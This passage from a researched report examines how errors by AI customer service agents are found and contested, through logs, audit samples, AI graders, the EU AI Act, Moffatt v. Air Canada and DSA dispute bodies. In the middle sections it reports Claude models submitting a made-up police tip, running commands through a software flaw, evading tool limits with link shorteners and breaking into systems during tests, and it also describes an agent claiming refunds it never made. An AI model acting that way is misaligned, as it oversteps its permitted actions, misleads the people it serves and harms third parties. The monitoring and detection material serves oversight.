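The more serious problem is that an AI reviewer may share the agent's misunderstandings, as Shi and DiFranzo warn, especially if both use the same or similar models. Suppose customers dispute 100 wrong decisions. The AI reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind 70 and confirms those, but it catches 90% of the other 30, so it corrects 27. A hurried employee who catches only half of the errors, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, corrects 50. The AI reviewer would correct more errors than the employee only if it shared fewer than about 44 of the agent's errors.

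An overlap of 70% is plausible. In Sharma's fraud study, the agent could see the classifier's score, and the classifier also made 15 of the agent's 21 errors. An AI reviewer that sees the agent's conclusion could be misled in the same way. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether a language model relies too much on another tool's assurances. It also tries remedies that have worked with people, such as making the model commit to an answer first.

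Buying the reviewer from a different supplier may reduce the overlap, but it won't remove errors that come from the operator's instructions. Any company's reviewer will confirm Irene's freeze if it follows the address rule. An employee with the same instructions may do the same, unless they have the authority to depart from the rule.

An operator could use both kinds of reviewer by letting the AI reviewer reverse decisions but not uphold them. The buyer of the cracked lamp could then get his 40 euros within a minute if the AI reviewer reversed the refusal, and otherwise his case would go to a person. More customers might dispute refusals they knew were correct, but the operator could probably afford a few undeserved refunds when the sums are small. In Irene's case, the company would want a person to check before releasing the $9,000, as well as before keeping it frozen. If Article 22 covers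 the freeze, she can insist that a person review it.

### What makes a second look credible

A customer who loses an appeal has to decide whether to believe the reviewer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) examines when people accept power over them as rightful, which is a separate question from whether its decisions are accurate. Abiri argues that a credible review needs an easy way to challenge a decision, a forum that people recognise as impartial, and remedies that put things right.

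Many existing appeals would not meet Abiri's detailed requirements. The organisation would have to publish short deadlines, and a failure to reply would not count as a refusal. It could not choose which cases the reviewer may hear, and it would have to give the reviewer the record, including information about the AI system where the decision depends on it. A private company could use an internal unit for the review if it kept the unit separate and let customers go to an outside body next. Irene would receive a letter linking the decision to factors the company had already published, so she could check whether the reviewer had considered her lease.

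These proposals come from legal and political theory, and Abiri did not test them. They draw on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, which found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when an authority listens to them, treats them with respect and explains its reasons. An operator could misuse this finding, since a polite hearing and a well-written letter may also persuade a customer to accept a wrong decision. Abiri warns that organisations can get people to defer to them by displaying procedures that change very little.

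The best protection Abiri offers against such a display is a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. If the payment company's register listed forty reversals of freezes that had followed a change of address, but no change to the address rule, anyone could see that the reviewers kept correcting the same error.

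## What the operator can find without complaints

A register of appeals covers only the decisions that customers disputed. An operator has to look for errors in the other decisions itself. It can do this even if customers cannot reach a person, because it can store every conversation and every action the AI agent takes.

### Logs of the agent's actions

A log records the messages the agent exchanged, the backend tools it called, the data those tools returned and the time of each step. A transcript contains only the messages. If the agent tells the buyer of the cracked lamp that it has refunded his 40 euros, the problem looks solved in the transcript even if no refund was made. The operator can check the log to see whether the agent called the refund tool and whether the payment went through. Software can compare what the agent said with what it did in every conversation and catch an agent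 that announces refunds or transfers it never made.

A log is less useful for finding bad decisions, because Irene's freeze appears in it as a tool call that worked. But once somebody discovers the address rule, the company can search the log for every freeze that followed a change of address and release the money without waiting for the customers to complain. It can do this reliably only if the log also records which model and instructions the agent was using at the time.

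A search can also miss the logs that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests should have run offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

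Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An operator looking for wrongful freezes cannot filter transcripts this easily, because a wrongful freeze and a justified one can look the same in the log.

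### Audit samples

People can investigate cases that software can't sort. Suppose Irene's payment company picks 500 of its agent's 100,000 monthly decisions at random and has employees check them. If 2% of all decisions are wrong, the sample will contain 10 errors on average. The number will usually fall between 4 and 16, so one month's sample can reveal a large increase in errors but not a rise from 2% to 2.5%.

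Rare faults are much harder to find. If the address rule affects 1 decision in 1,000, it harms 100 customers a month, but the chance that a sample of 500 contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. The chance of two or more, which might make an employee suspect a pattern, is 9%. The company would have to check about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding one. At 500 a month, that takes six months, during which the rule harms about 600 customers.

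Even if all 500 decisions in a sample are correct, the company can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.6%, which still allows for almost 600 wrong decisions a month.

Checking more cases costs money. At 15 minutes each, 500 cases take 125 hours a month, most of one employee's time, and 3,000 would need about five employees. The company can avoid much of this cost by choosing which cases to check. Suppose the agent freezes 2,000 accounts a month, including the 100 that the address rule freezes wrongly. A random sample of 100 freezes would take 25 hours to check and would include five of the wrongful ones on average, and almost certainly at least one.

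A targeted sample provides no information about decisions outside the target, so the company might check 200 freezes and 300 other decisions. Suppose its employees find 10 errors among the freezes and 6 among the rest. That is 16 errors in 500 cases, or 3.2%, but this overstates the overall error rate because freezes make up 40% of the sample and only 2% of all decisions. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all decisions gives about 2.1%.

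Managers can sensibly target cases that involve large sums, recent changes to the agent's instructions or customers who rarely complain. But they can only target faults they have thought of, which is a good reason to keep part of the sample random.

### Why complaints and audits find different faults

Random audits are best at finding common errors, whether or not customers notice them, while complaints are better at finding rare errors that hurt customers. The table applies the complaint formula to two invented faults. In the first, the agent wrongly freezes customers' accounts. Of those affected, 90% notice, and 40% of those who notice try to report it. In the second, the agent pays refunds that are slightly too small. Only 1% of those affected notice, and 10% of those who notice try to report it. As before, 90% of complaints get through with a human fallback and 5% without one.

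| | Wrongful freezes | Refunds slightly too small |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per month | 100 | 2,000 |
| Complaints received with a human fallback | 32 | 2 |
| Complaints received without one | 2 | 0.1 |
| Errors in a random audit of 500 | 0.5 | 10 |

An operator that closes its human fallback is about as likely as before to discover the small refunds, because it was never going to learn about them from complaints. But it loses most of its information about the freezes, which a random audit is also likely to miss. Replacing the fallback with a random audit could therefore make the operator better at finding small errors and worse at finding those that leave someone unable to pay the rent.

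### When the record itself is wrong

Both calculations assume that an employee who checks a wrong decision can see that it is wrong, but the employee often lacks the evidence. Suppose a courier's records show that a parcel was delivered, but the driver left it at the wrong house, and only the customer knows that she doesn't have it. She asks for a refund. The agent looks up the delivery, politely explains the policy and refuses. It acted correctly given the record, so an employee who reads the transcript alongside the same record will approve the refusal.

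This is the missing-truth problem, and a larger sample doesn't solve it. If half of the company's errors come from wrong or incomplete records, employees who read only the files will find at most 5 of the 10 errors in an average sample of 500. They will report an average error rate of at most 1%, no matter how many months they continue.

The operator has to get information from outside the file. For a small part of the sample, an employee could call the customer, ask the courier for a photograph of the doorstep or, in Irene's case, call the hotel. Each check takes longer and costs more, but investigating 50 cases this way can reveal a whole category of error that reading 500 transcripts would miss.

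### AI systems as graders

Employees can read only a fraction of the conversations, so an operator may have a language model grade all of them. The model receives the transcript, preferably with the log and the company's policy, and returns a score or flags a possible error. It can grade 100,000 conversations a month, but at that volume even a low error rate produces many wrong grades.

Suppose 2% of 100,000 conversations contain an error, and the grader flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. It would flag 1,600 bad conversations and 9,800 good ones, so only 14% of its flags would be right. Even so, a random sample of 500 flagged conversations would contain about 70 errors, seven times as many as a random sample of 500 from all conversations. Employees should also check some unflagged conversations, since any fault that the grader doesn't recognise will be among them.

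The grader's flags are a poor measure of the error rate unless the company knows how accurate the grader is. In the example, the grader flags 11.4% of conversations. The company can calculate the true error rate of 2% if it knows that the grader wrongly flags 10% of good conversations. If it believes that figure is 11%, it will calculate 0.6% instead.

Test results suggest that AI graders can be wrong often. In Dialpad's 2026 tests, the strictest and the most lenient grader gave the same agent pass rates 25 percentage points apart. If two such graders grade the same conversations, they must disagree about at least a quarter of them, and one of them is wrong each time. The less accurate grader must therefore misjudge at least one conversation in eight. The share could be much higher, because both graders can also be wrong about the same conversation. Newer models may do better, and an operator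 can measure its own grader's accuracy by testing it on conversations that employees have already investigated.

Like an AI reviewer, a grader can also share the agent's misunderstandings. One that relies on the courier's record will approve the refused refund.

Software can also check an action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that recognises when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A payment company could similarly require an employee to review any freeze above a certain sum before it takes effect, though the delay might give a real thief time to empty the account.

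### Alarms on outcomes

An operator can also detect a fault without reading conversations. It can record how many accounts the agent freezes, how many refunds the agent refuses and how many customers come back, and have software raise an alarm when one of these numbers moves too far from normal.

The address rule adds 100 wrongful freezes a month. If the agent normally freezes about 2,000 accounts a month, the rise is hard to distinguish from chance, and an alarm with a strict threshold of five standard deviations takes five months to go off. But if only 40 of those 2,000 freezes normally involve customers who have just moved, freezes of recent movers jump from 40 to 140 a month, and an alarm that counts them separately goes off in about three days.

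These alarms don't depend on customers noticing or reporting anything, so they work just as well without a human fallback. But someone must have chosen the right category. The alarms also need a normal period for comparison, so a fault that was there when the agent started work becomes part of the baseline. Operators can partly avoid this by introducing a new agent to a random half of their customers and comparing the halves, as long as the old system doesn't have the same fault.

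An alarm also doesn't show whether the freezes are wrong. Thieves may have started targeting people who move house, in which case the freezes are justified. Somebody still has to investigate a few cases.

### Asking customers afterwards

A follow-up survey can collect facts that only the customer knows, but its timing matters. If the agent falsely tells a customer that a person will call, she may give it a good rating at the end of the chat and a terrible one a week later. A specific question, such as "Did the 40 euros reach your account?", also works better than asking whether she is satisfied, because it may prompt her to check.

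Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose the company emails a survey to 2,000 customers, of whom 40 (2%) suffered an error, and 10% of the others reply. The 40 will make up 3.9% of the replies if they are angry and reply at twice that rate, but 1% if they have given up on the company and reply at half that rate. Telephoning 100 randomly chosen customers, and trying again when they don't answer, may give a better estimate than emailing thousands.

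Surveys also miss errors that customers can't recognise, and people who never dealt with the agent but suffered from what it did.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, a Claude model affected people who had never dealt with it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website about unsolved murders at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and made up a sighting of someone matching a description near the street named on the page.

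No customer had asked Claude to submit the false tip. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

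Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, or used link shorteners to evade one of its tools' limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins during its security tests. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

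The police took the false tip more seriously. They pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families and investigators trying to find answers, and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

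According to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, so detection took 72 days and reporting another nine. Faster reporting would have helped only a little, because for most of the delay nobody at Anthropic knew what its model had done.

The two accounts are compatible. The tip apparently did little harm because it went to spam, which Anthropic didn't control. A detective who had read it might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

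The police could not have complained about an AI model, because they didn't know one had written to them. Anyone investigating could have discovered this only from Anthropic's own records. Even a grader that read the transcript that night might have approved it if it checked only whether the model had obeyed its list of prohibitions. To catch the problem, the grader would have needed to consider whether the people who received the form would object.

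### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires some internal checks for high-risk systems. It divides the duties between the deployer, which uses the system, and the provider, which develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An operator that buys an AI agent is usually the deployer, while one that builds its own is both.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and immediately report any serious incident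 they identify to the provider and the authorities.

Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after release. It doesn't set a sample size or expressly require them to ask the people affected, so a provider could comply without ever discovering that the underlying records are wrong.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and some other cases. If the same rule had covered the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic's nine days would have met the deadline, because the 72 days before the discovery wouldn't have counted.

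Most customer service agents fall outside all four articles. Besides credit scoring and public benefit decisions, Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists recruitment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. Agents that refuse refunds, trace parcels or close shopping accounts are not in the annex, and its exemption for fraud detection probably excludes the agent that froze Irene's account. The annex covers agents that set the price of a person's health insurance, but apparently not those that handle the person's claims.

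Even for high-risk systems, the main duties have yet to begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, for the uses in Annex III, Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain Articles 14 and 26, has been postponed to 2 December 2027. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably have little effect on these uses before then. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry's association Leaseurope.

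Customers already have one protection. The Slovenian communications regulator AKOS says the postponement doesn't cover the transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people. Any AI agent, high-risk or not, must therefore let customers know that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

### Who sees the results

An operator that runs all these checks may know more about its agent's errors than any regulator or journalist, and it decides who else finds out. Within the company, the results may go first to a manager whose bonus depends on the containment rate. That manager can choose a smaller sample, count doubtful cases as correct or postpone a repair that would increase the number of transfers. An audit team that reports to someone else has less reason to do any of these things.

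An operator can also choose not to investigate a problem when it suspects the findings would be embarrassing. Australia's welfare department, for example, never estimated how many Robodebt debts were too high.

Anthropic searched its transcripts and published what it found. But only Anthropic held the transcripts, so it decided which ones to search and how to describe the harm. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names an outsider can't easily check whether the impact really was minimal. After one of the security incidents, Anthropic released a transcript so that others could build on its analysis.

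Letting outsiders see the data can help even before they read it. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts because it was preparing material for METR. An operator could go further by letting an outside auditor draw the random sample, since a company that picks its own cases can pick easy ones. The auditor could read the files on the company's premises to protect customers' privacy.

A published error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the operator chose the cases, who checked them and whether anyone contacted the customers. "99% of decisions correct" could mean that employees investigated 500 cases thoroughly, or that a language model compared transcripts with the same faulty records the agent had used. Irene probably won't see even that figure. Even if the company's auditors have found other freezes exactly like hers, she would still have to argue her case as if it were the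 first.

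## Regulators, courts and other outside routes

An outside route could help Irene because the person who decides her case doesn't work for the payment company. Dissatisfied customers in many countries have six such routes. The costs and delays in the table are approximate because the rules differ from place to place.

| Route | Who may use it | Cost to the user | Usual delay | Binds the operator? | What it can fix |
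|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Anyone can send a report | Free | Months or years | Yes, if it takes action | The system, seldom one case |
| Ombudsman | Consumers, sometimes very small businesses | Free | Weeks or months | Often | Mainly one case |
| Small-claims court | Anyone, up to a money limit | A fee, which the loser usually repays | Months, sometimes over a year | Yes | One case |
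| Reversal of a card payment | The person who paid | Usually free | Weeks or months | In practice, through the card network's rules | One payment |
| Journalist | Anyone with a story | Free | Hours, if a journalist takes it up | No | Usually one case |
| Group action | People with the same complaint | Often a share of the compensation | Years | Yes | Many cases, sometimes the system |

### What Irene can use

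A financial regulator can order the payment company to change how it freezes accounts, but regulators rarely settle individual customers' disputes. Irene's report would be useful mainly as evidence, and she might never hear what happened to it. A data protection authority can enforce her right to human intervention, but it would not do so by Friday.

In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service decides individual complaints from very small businesses as well as consumers. The payment company would get time to reply first, normally 15 business days. If Irene then accepted the ombudsman's decision, the company would have to comply. EU countries must provide a way to settle payment disputes out of court, but they may restrict it to consumers, which could exclude her.

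California lets an individual claim up to $12,500 in small-claims court but a company only $6,250, so Irene could sue there for her $9,000 if she trades under her own name, but not if she has set up a company. She wouldn't need a lawyer. A higher court could urgently order the company holding the money to release it, but hiring a lawyer to ask for that might cost more than the rent.

Irene can't have a card payment reversed, because only the payer can request that. The hotel could, if it paid by card and its bank accepted the reason. It would get the $9,000 back and could send the money to another of Irene's accounts. But the payment company might take the reversal as further evidence of fraud. The buyer of the cracked lamp has a much better chance of recovering his money this way. He sends his bank a photograph of the crack, the bank takes 40 euros back from the shop, and the shop has to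 make its case if it objects. Card networks can also penalise shops with many reversals, which gives the shop a reason to look for the cause.

A group action requires other people with the same problem, but Irene has never heard of the florist or the dentist. In the EU, consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many consumers, but she isn't acting as a consumer. In the United States, companies' terms often prohibit customers from suing as a group. Even a successful action can leave claimants with less than they expect. Much of the subpostmasters' settlements went to legal costs and funders.

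### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a customer service chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family.

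The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket for C$794.98, then a return ticket for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

Moffatt could reach people at Air Canada throughout. On the first day, an employee said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, though there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it after travelling. In February 2023, after seeing a screenshot of the chat, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

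Moffatt took the case to the tribunal without a lawyer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The words "a separate legal entity" are Rivers's paraphrase, though people often quote them as Air Canada's own. The airline's argument was broader and, if Rivers had accepted it, might also have freed Air Canada from liability for what its employees told customers on the telephone.

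Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement negligently, the customer must have reasonably relied on it, and the customer must have lost something as a result.

Air Canada owed this duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot's statement was misleading, and Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page, since the airline was responsible for its whole website. Air Canada argued that the correct information was on another page, but Rivers said it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers therefore found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, and accepted that Moffatt would not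 have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

The airline also relied on its contract with passengers but didn't supply the relevant part, so that defence failed. It didn't provide evidence of what the reduced fare would have been either, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and the $125 Moffatt had paid in fees. The order came almost 15 months after Moffatt first requested the money. The tribunal made two arithmetic errors. The tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not $1,630.36, and the reduced fares with taxes and charges come to $969.48, not $979.48. Moffatt should have received $20 more. Hardly anyone would reopen a case over $20, so small errors can go uncorrected even when a person makes the decision.

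### What the ruling settles

After *Moffatt*, a company would be unwise to argue that its chatbot is responsible for what it tells customers. But this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and a company that supplied its contract and evidence might do better than Air Canada. The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on liability for pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't depend on whether it used a language model.

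The ruling would help Irene less than it helped Moffatt, because her payment company's agent froze her money rather than giving her false information that she relied on. *Moffatt* would matter only if the company tried to blame the agent. Irene would have to argue that the company broke its contract by keeping the $9,000, and the company would probably point to a term that lets it hold suspicious payments. The court would then have to decide whether the suspicion was still reasonable once she had sent the lease.

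The tribunal also didn't order Air Canada to correct the chatbot, and any other passenger who had received the same advice would have had to bring a separate claim.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes two later American cases involving companies that make AI systems. In one, job applicants sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, alleging that it discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected this argument but has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated. The ruling could matter to Irene if her payment company bought its fraud scores from a supplier, since the supplier might also argue that it only provides a tool.

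The other case involves Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Families sued over harm to teenagers, and the company argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech. In an early ruling, a federal judge treated the chatbot as a product instead. The company introduced age checks and restricted minors' chats before any of the individual cases ended.

Both cases make it harder for a company to avoid a claim by arguing that someone else made the decision or that its software is an independent speaker. Neither case decides who pays when an AI customer service agent wrongly refuses a refund or freezes an account.

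### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, gives social media users in the EU an outside route for disputes with platforms. It doesn't cover Irene's frozen payment, because her payment company isn't an online platform, but it could apply if Instagram also disabled the page where she shows her chairs.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the decision was wrong. Platforms must have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and must make those decisions "not solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

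This could mean that a person must look at every complaint. A contributor to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording seems to let staff supervise the process without examining each complaint. On that reading, a platform could let software decide 10,000 complaints while an employee checked a few hundred. The words "not solely" and a recital that calls for human review where platforms use automated means both support the stricter reading. But the looser one would save platforms a great deal of money, which gives them a strong incentive to adopt it until a court rules against it.

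Meta said in March 2026 that people would play a central role in its most critical decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. For *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) asked the company whether it guaranteed human oversight of an appeal, and it did not answer. One of the people she interviewed, the Berlin journalist Fran Soza Martínez, followed the link to appeal and read that Meta was already reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any.

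Users have also had no way to send Meta evidence with an appeal, such as proof that a page belonged to them. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta's commitments became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and the company has four months to carry them out. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that users will get a text box to explain their complaint and will be able to attach up to three files.

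Irene could then attach her lease, but the promises leave open whether a person would read it. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to say who examines the evidence and how much of the work it automates. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of its case didn't mean Meta was complying with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission has no other case open about Meta's complaint routes.

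The case shows that a regulator can be slow but can also help people who never complained. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The text box will therefore arrive almost three years later, too late for anyone banned at the start, but every user in the EU will get it.

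### Independent dispute bodies

If Instagram rejects Irene's complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) write in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that there are eleven such bodies, all currently free to users.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that this fee structure rewards quantity over quality and call for research into its effects. Their concern is reasonable, because a body paid per case has a reason to take many cases and decide them quickly. The fee also gives platforms a reason to keep quiet about the dispute bodies. A platform pays the same amount whether its own decision was right or wrong, so it can save money either by making fewer mistakes or by letting fewer users know they can bring a dispute. Platforms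 must tell users about these bodies, but according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) they have made no progress in doing so clearly.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the eleven. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, out of more than 65,000 since it opened in November 2024. The centre has more than doubled its team of reviewers and cut its average turnaround by two weeks. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report. Like the health insurers' overturn rates, this figure isn't an error rate.

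The words "where it could review the content" conceal the main problem. The centre has to ask the platform for the deleted post or for whatever led to the ban. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. Its earlier report, on the year to March 2026, breaks down the results:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user, without content from the platform | 7,378 | 72% |
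| Content reviewed, platform's decision overturned | 1,714 | 17% |
| Content reviewed, platform's decision upheld | 1,193 | 12% |

People who had lost an account fared worst. More than 5,000 of their disputes fell within Appeals Centre Europe's remit, but by the end of March it had received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150, or under 3%. It sided with the user in about a third of those. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile text. Meta has since improved somewhat, but the centre says users on all platforms still often get no meaningful outcome. Google sent two of the more than 850 pieces of content the centre requested over the latest year.

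Winning by default does little for the user, because the centre's decisions don't bind platforms. Irene could wait about two months, the average in the year to March, and receive a decision in her favour that Instagram doesn't have to follow. Platforms sometimes comply. TikTok told the centre it had implemented a decision for a Romanian user whose account it had suspended over a post that was not hate speech. But platforms don't consistently report whether they comply, so outsiders don't know how often they do.

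### Meta's mistaken bans and the press

For months in 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram and Facebook accounts. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and more than 500 people wrote to the BBC, which published *Angry, confused and worried about police*. The accusation made it harder to ask for help, because people had to repeat it to anyone they asked.

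Meta's own appeals were slow or reached the wrong decision. CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* describes Talon Doak, a Calgary DJ who appealed at once and was told to expect a reply in one to two days, but was still waiting after about 130 days. In another case, from Slashdot's summary of the BBC's reporting, a human moderator apparently checked and upheld a user's ban in June. Meta restored the account at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong.

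Questions from journalists worked much faster. A woman who had lost her dress shop's Instagram page got her accounts back after the BBC sent questions to Meta's press office. The shop's page stayed up, but Meta suspended her personal account again five minutes later, evidently because whatever had flagged her was still running.

Publicity also depends on who the user is. In October 2026, Instagram disabled the account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, on the day of its nationwide demonstrations. Meta restored the account within hours and apologised. Ballweber (2026), in *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte*, reports that Meta said an AI system had detected unusually high activity and flagged the account as a suspected bot. Irene's payment company made much the same mistake when it treated her largest order as a sign of theft, but her deposit wouldn't make the news.

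PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, had less success. Its founder, Ann Austin, told Ströbele Romero that she had paid for Meta Verified on Instagram and Facebook just to reach a person. She reached someone once, but they couldn't help. Meta disabled the account permanently after a few months, and some festivals stopped answering her messages.

Even if only 20,000 people had lost their Meta accounts by mistake in 2025, the 500 who wrote to the BBC would be one in forty, and the BBC could raise only some of their cases with Meta. A company can give those cases special attention and leave the rest to its ordinary appeals process. More than a year after the BBC's reports, journalists were still finding accounts that Meta had banned without a clear reason.

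### What outside bodies learn from complaints

Ombudsmen and regulators receive complaints from many people about the same company, so they can see patterns that no single customer can. The Australian Ombudsman's office was tracking Robodebt complaints separately within weeks of the full launch. In Germany, the regulator that enforces the DSA received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about accounts or services restricted without adequate reasons, and opened 26 proceedings, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). Opening a few proceedings can be a better use of staff than answering every complaint if each proceeding deals with a fault that affects thousands of users.

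Appeals Centre Europe also uses its cases to look for patterns. Three civil society groups sent it large numbers of posts that platforms had left up after users reported them as hate speech. It reviewed more than 1,000 and disagreed with the platforms in 68% of them. As far as it knew, platforms had put only a handful of those decisions into effect. It also passed examples to the Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks. A dispute body that cannot bind platforms can still be useful if it gives evidence to a regulator that can.

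An outside body can review only the kinds of cases it accepts. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe did not take disputes about child sexual abuse material, although accusations of this kind lay behind many of the mistaken bans. It has apparently widened its remit since. In the year to September, 29% of eligible Irish disputes concerned child exploitation and abuse, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026).

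AI tools can now help people find these bodies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 in 2024. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) attributes part of the increase to AI tools that suggested the Ombudsman to people looking for help with the EU administration. In the complaint formula, the tools seem to have raised the share of people who try to report a problem.

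The increase is good news if those people had real grievances and didn't know where to take them. It doesn't show how many of them used AI to write the complaint, or how many complaints fell within the Ombudsman's powers. It could also overload an office, because a 54% rise in complaints with the same staff cuts the time available for each by about 35%.

A chatbot could help Irene leave out the irrelevant parts of her story, name the right rule and attach the lease. It could also invent a rule, or turn one customer's annoyance into five pages that an official has to read. An ombudsman can limit these problems by asking for a few specific facts, such as the date of the freeze and any recent change of address. Those answers would also make similar cases easier to find, whether or not a chatbot wrote the rest of the letter.

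### How organisations resist

Someone who finds an outside route still has to deal with the operator's defence. Pi and colleagues studied 43 public disputes in which people made specific demands of organisations that built or used AI. They identified six ways in which organisations push back, and Irene's payment company could use all of them:

- deny responsibility, by blaming the supplier of its fraud scores
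- deny or play down the harm, by calling the freeze a brief precaution
- restrict challenges, by pointing to a term that bars group actions
- justify the system, by citing the thefts it has prevented
- avoid scrutiny, by treating the address rule as a trade secret
- make a small concession or delay, by releasing her money and leaving the rule in place

Some of these replies may be true. The software has probably prevented thefts, and publishing every detail of the rule would help thieves avoid it. The last tactic is the most effective at hiding a fault, because Irene has little reason to continue once she has her $9,000. Similarly, waiving one debt could prevent a tribunal from examining Robodebt's averaging method.

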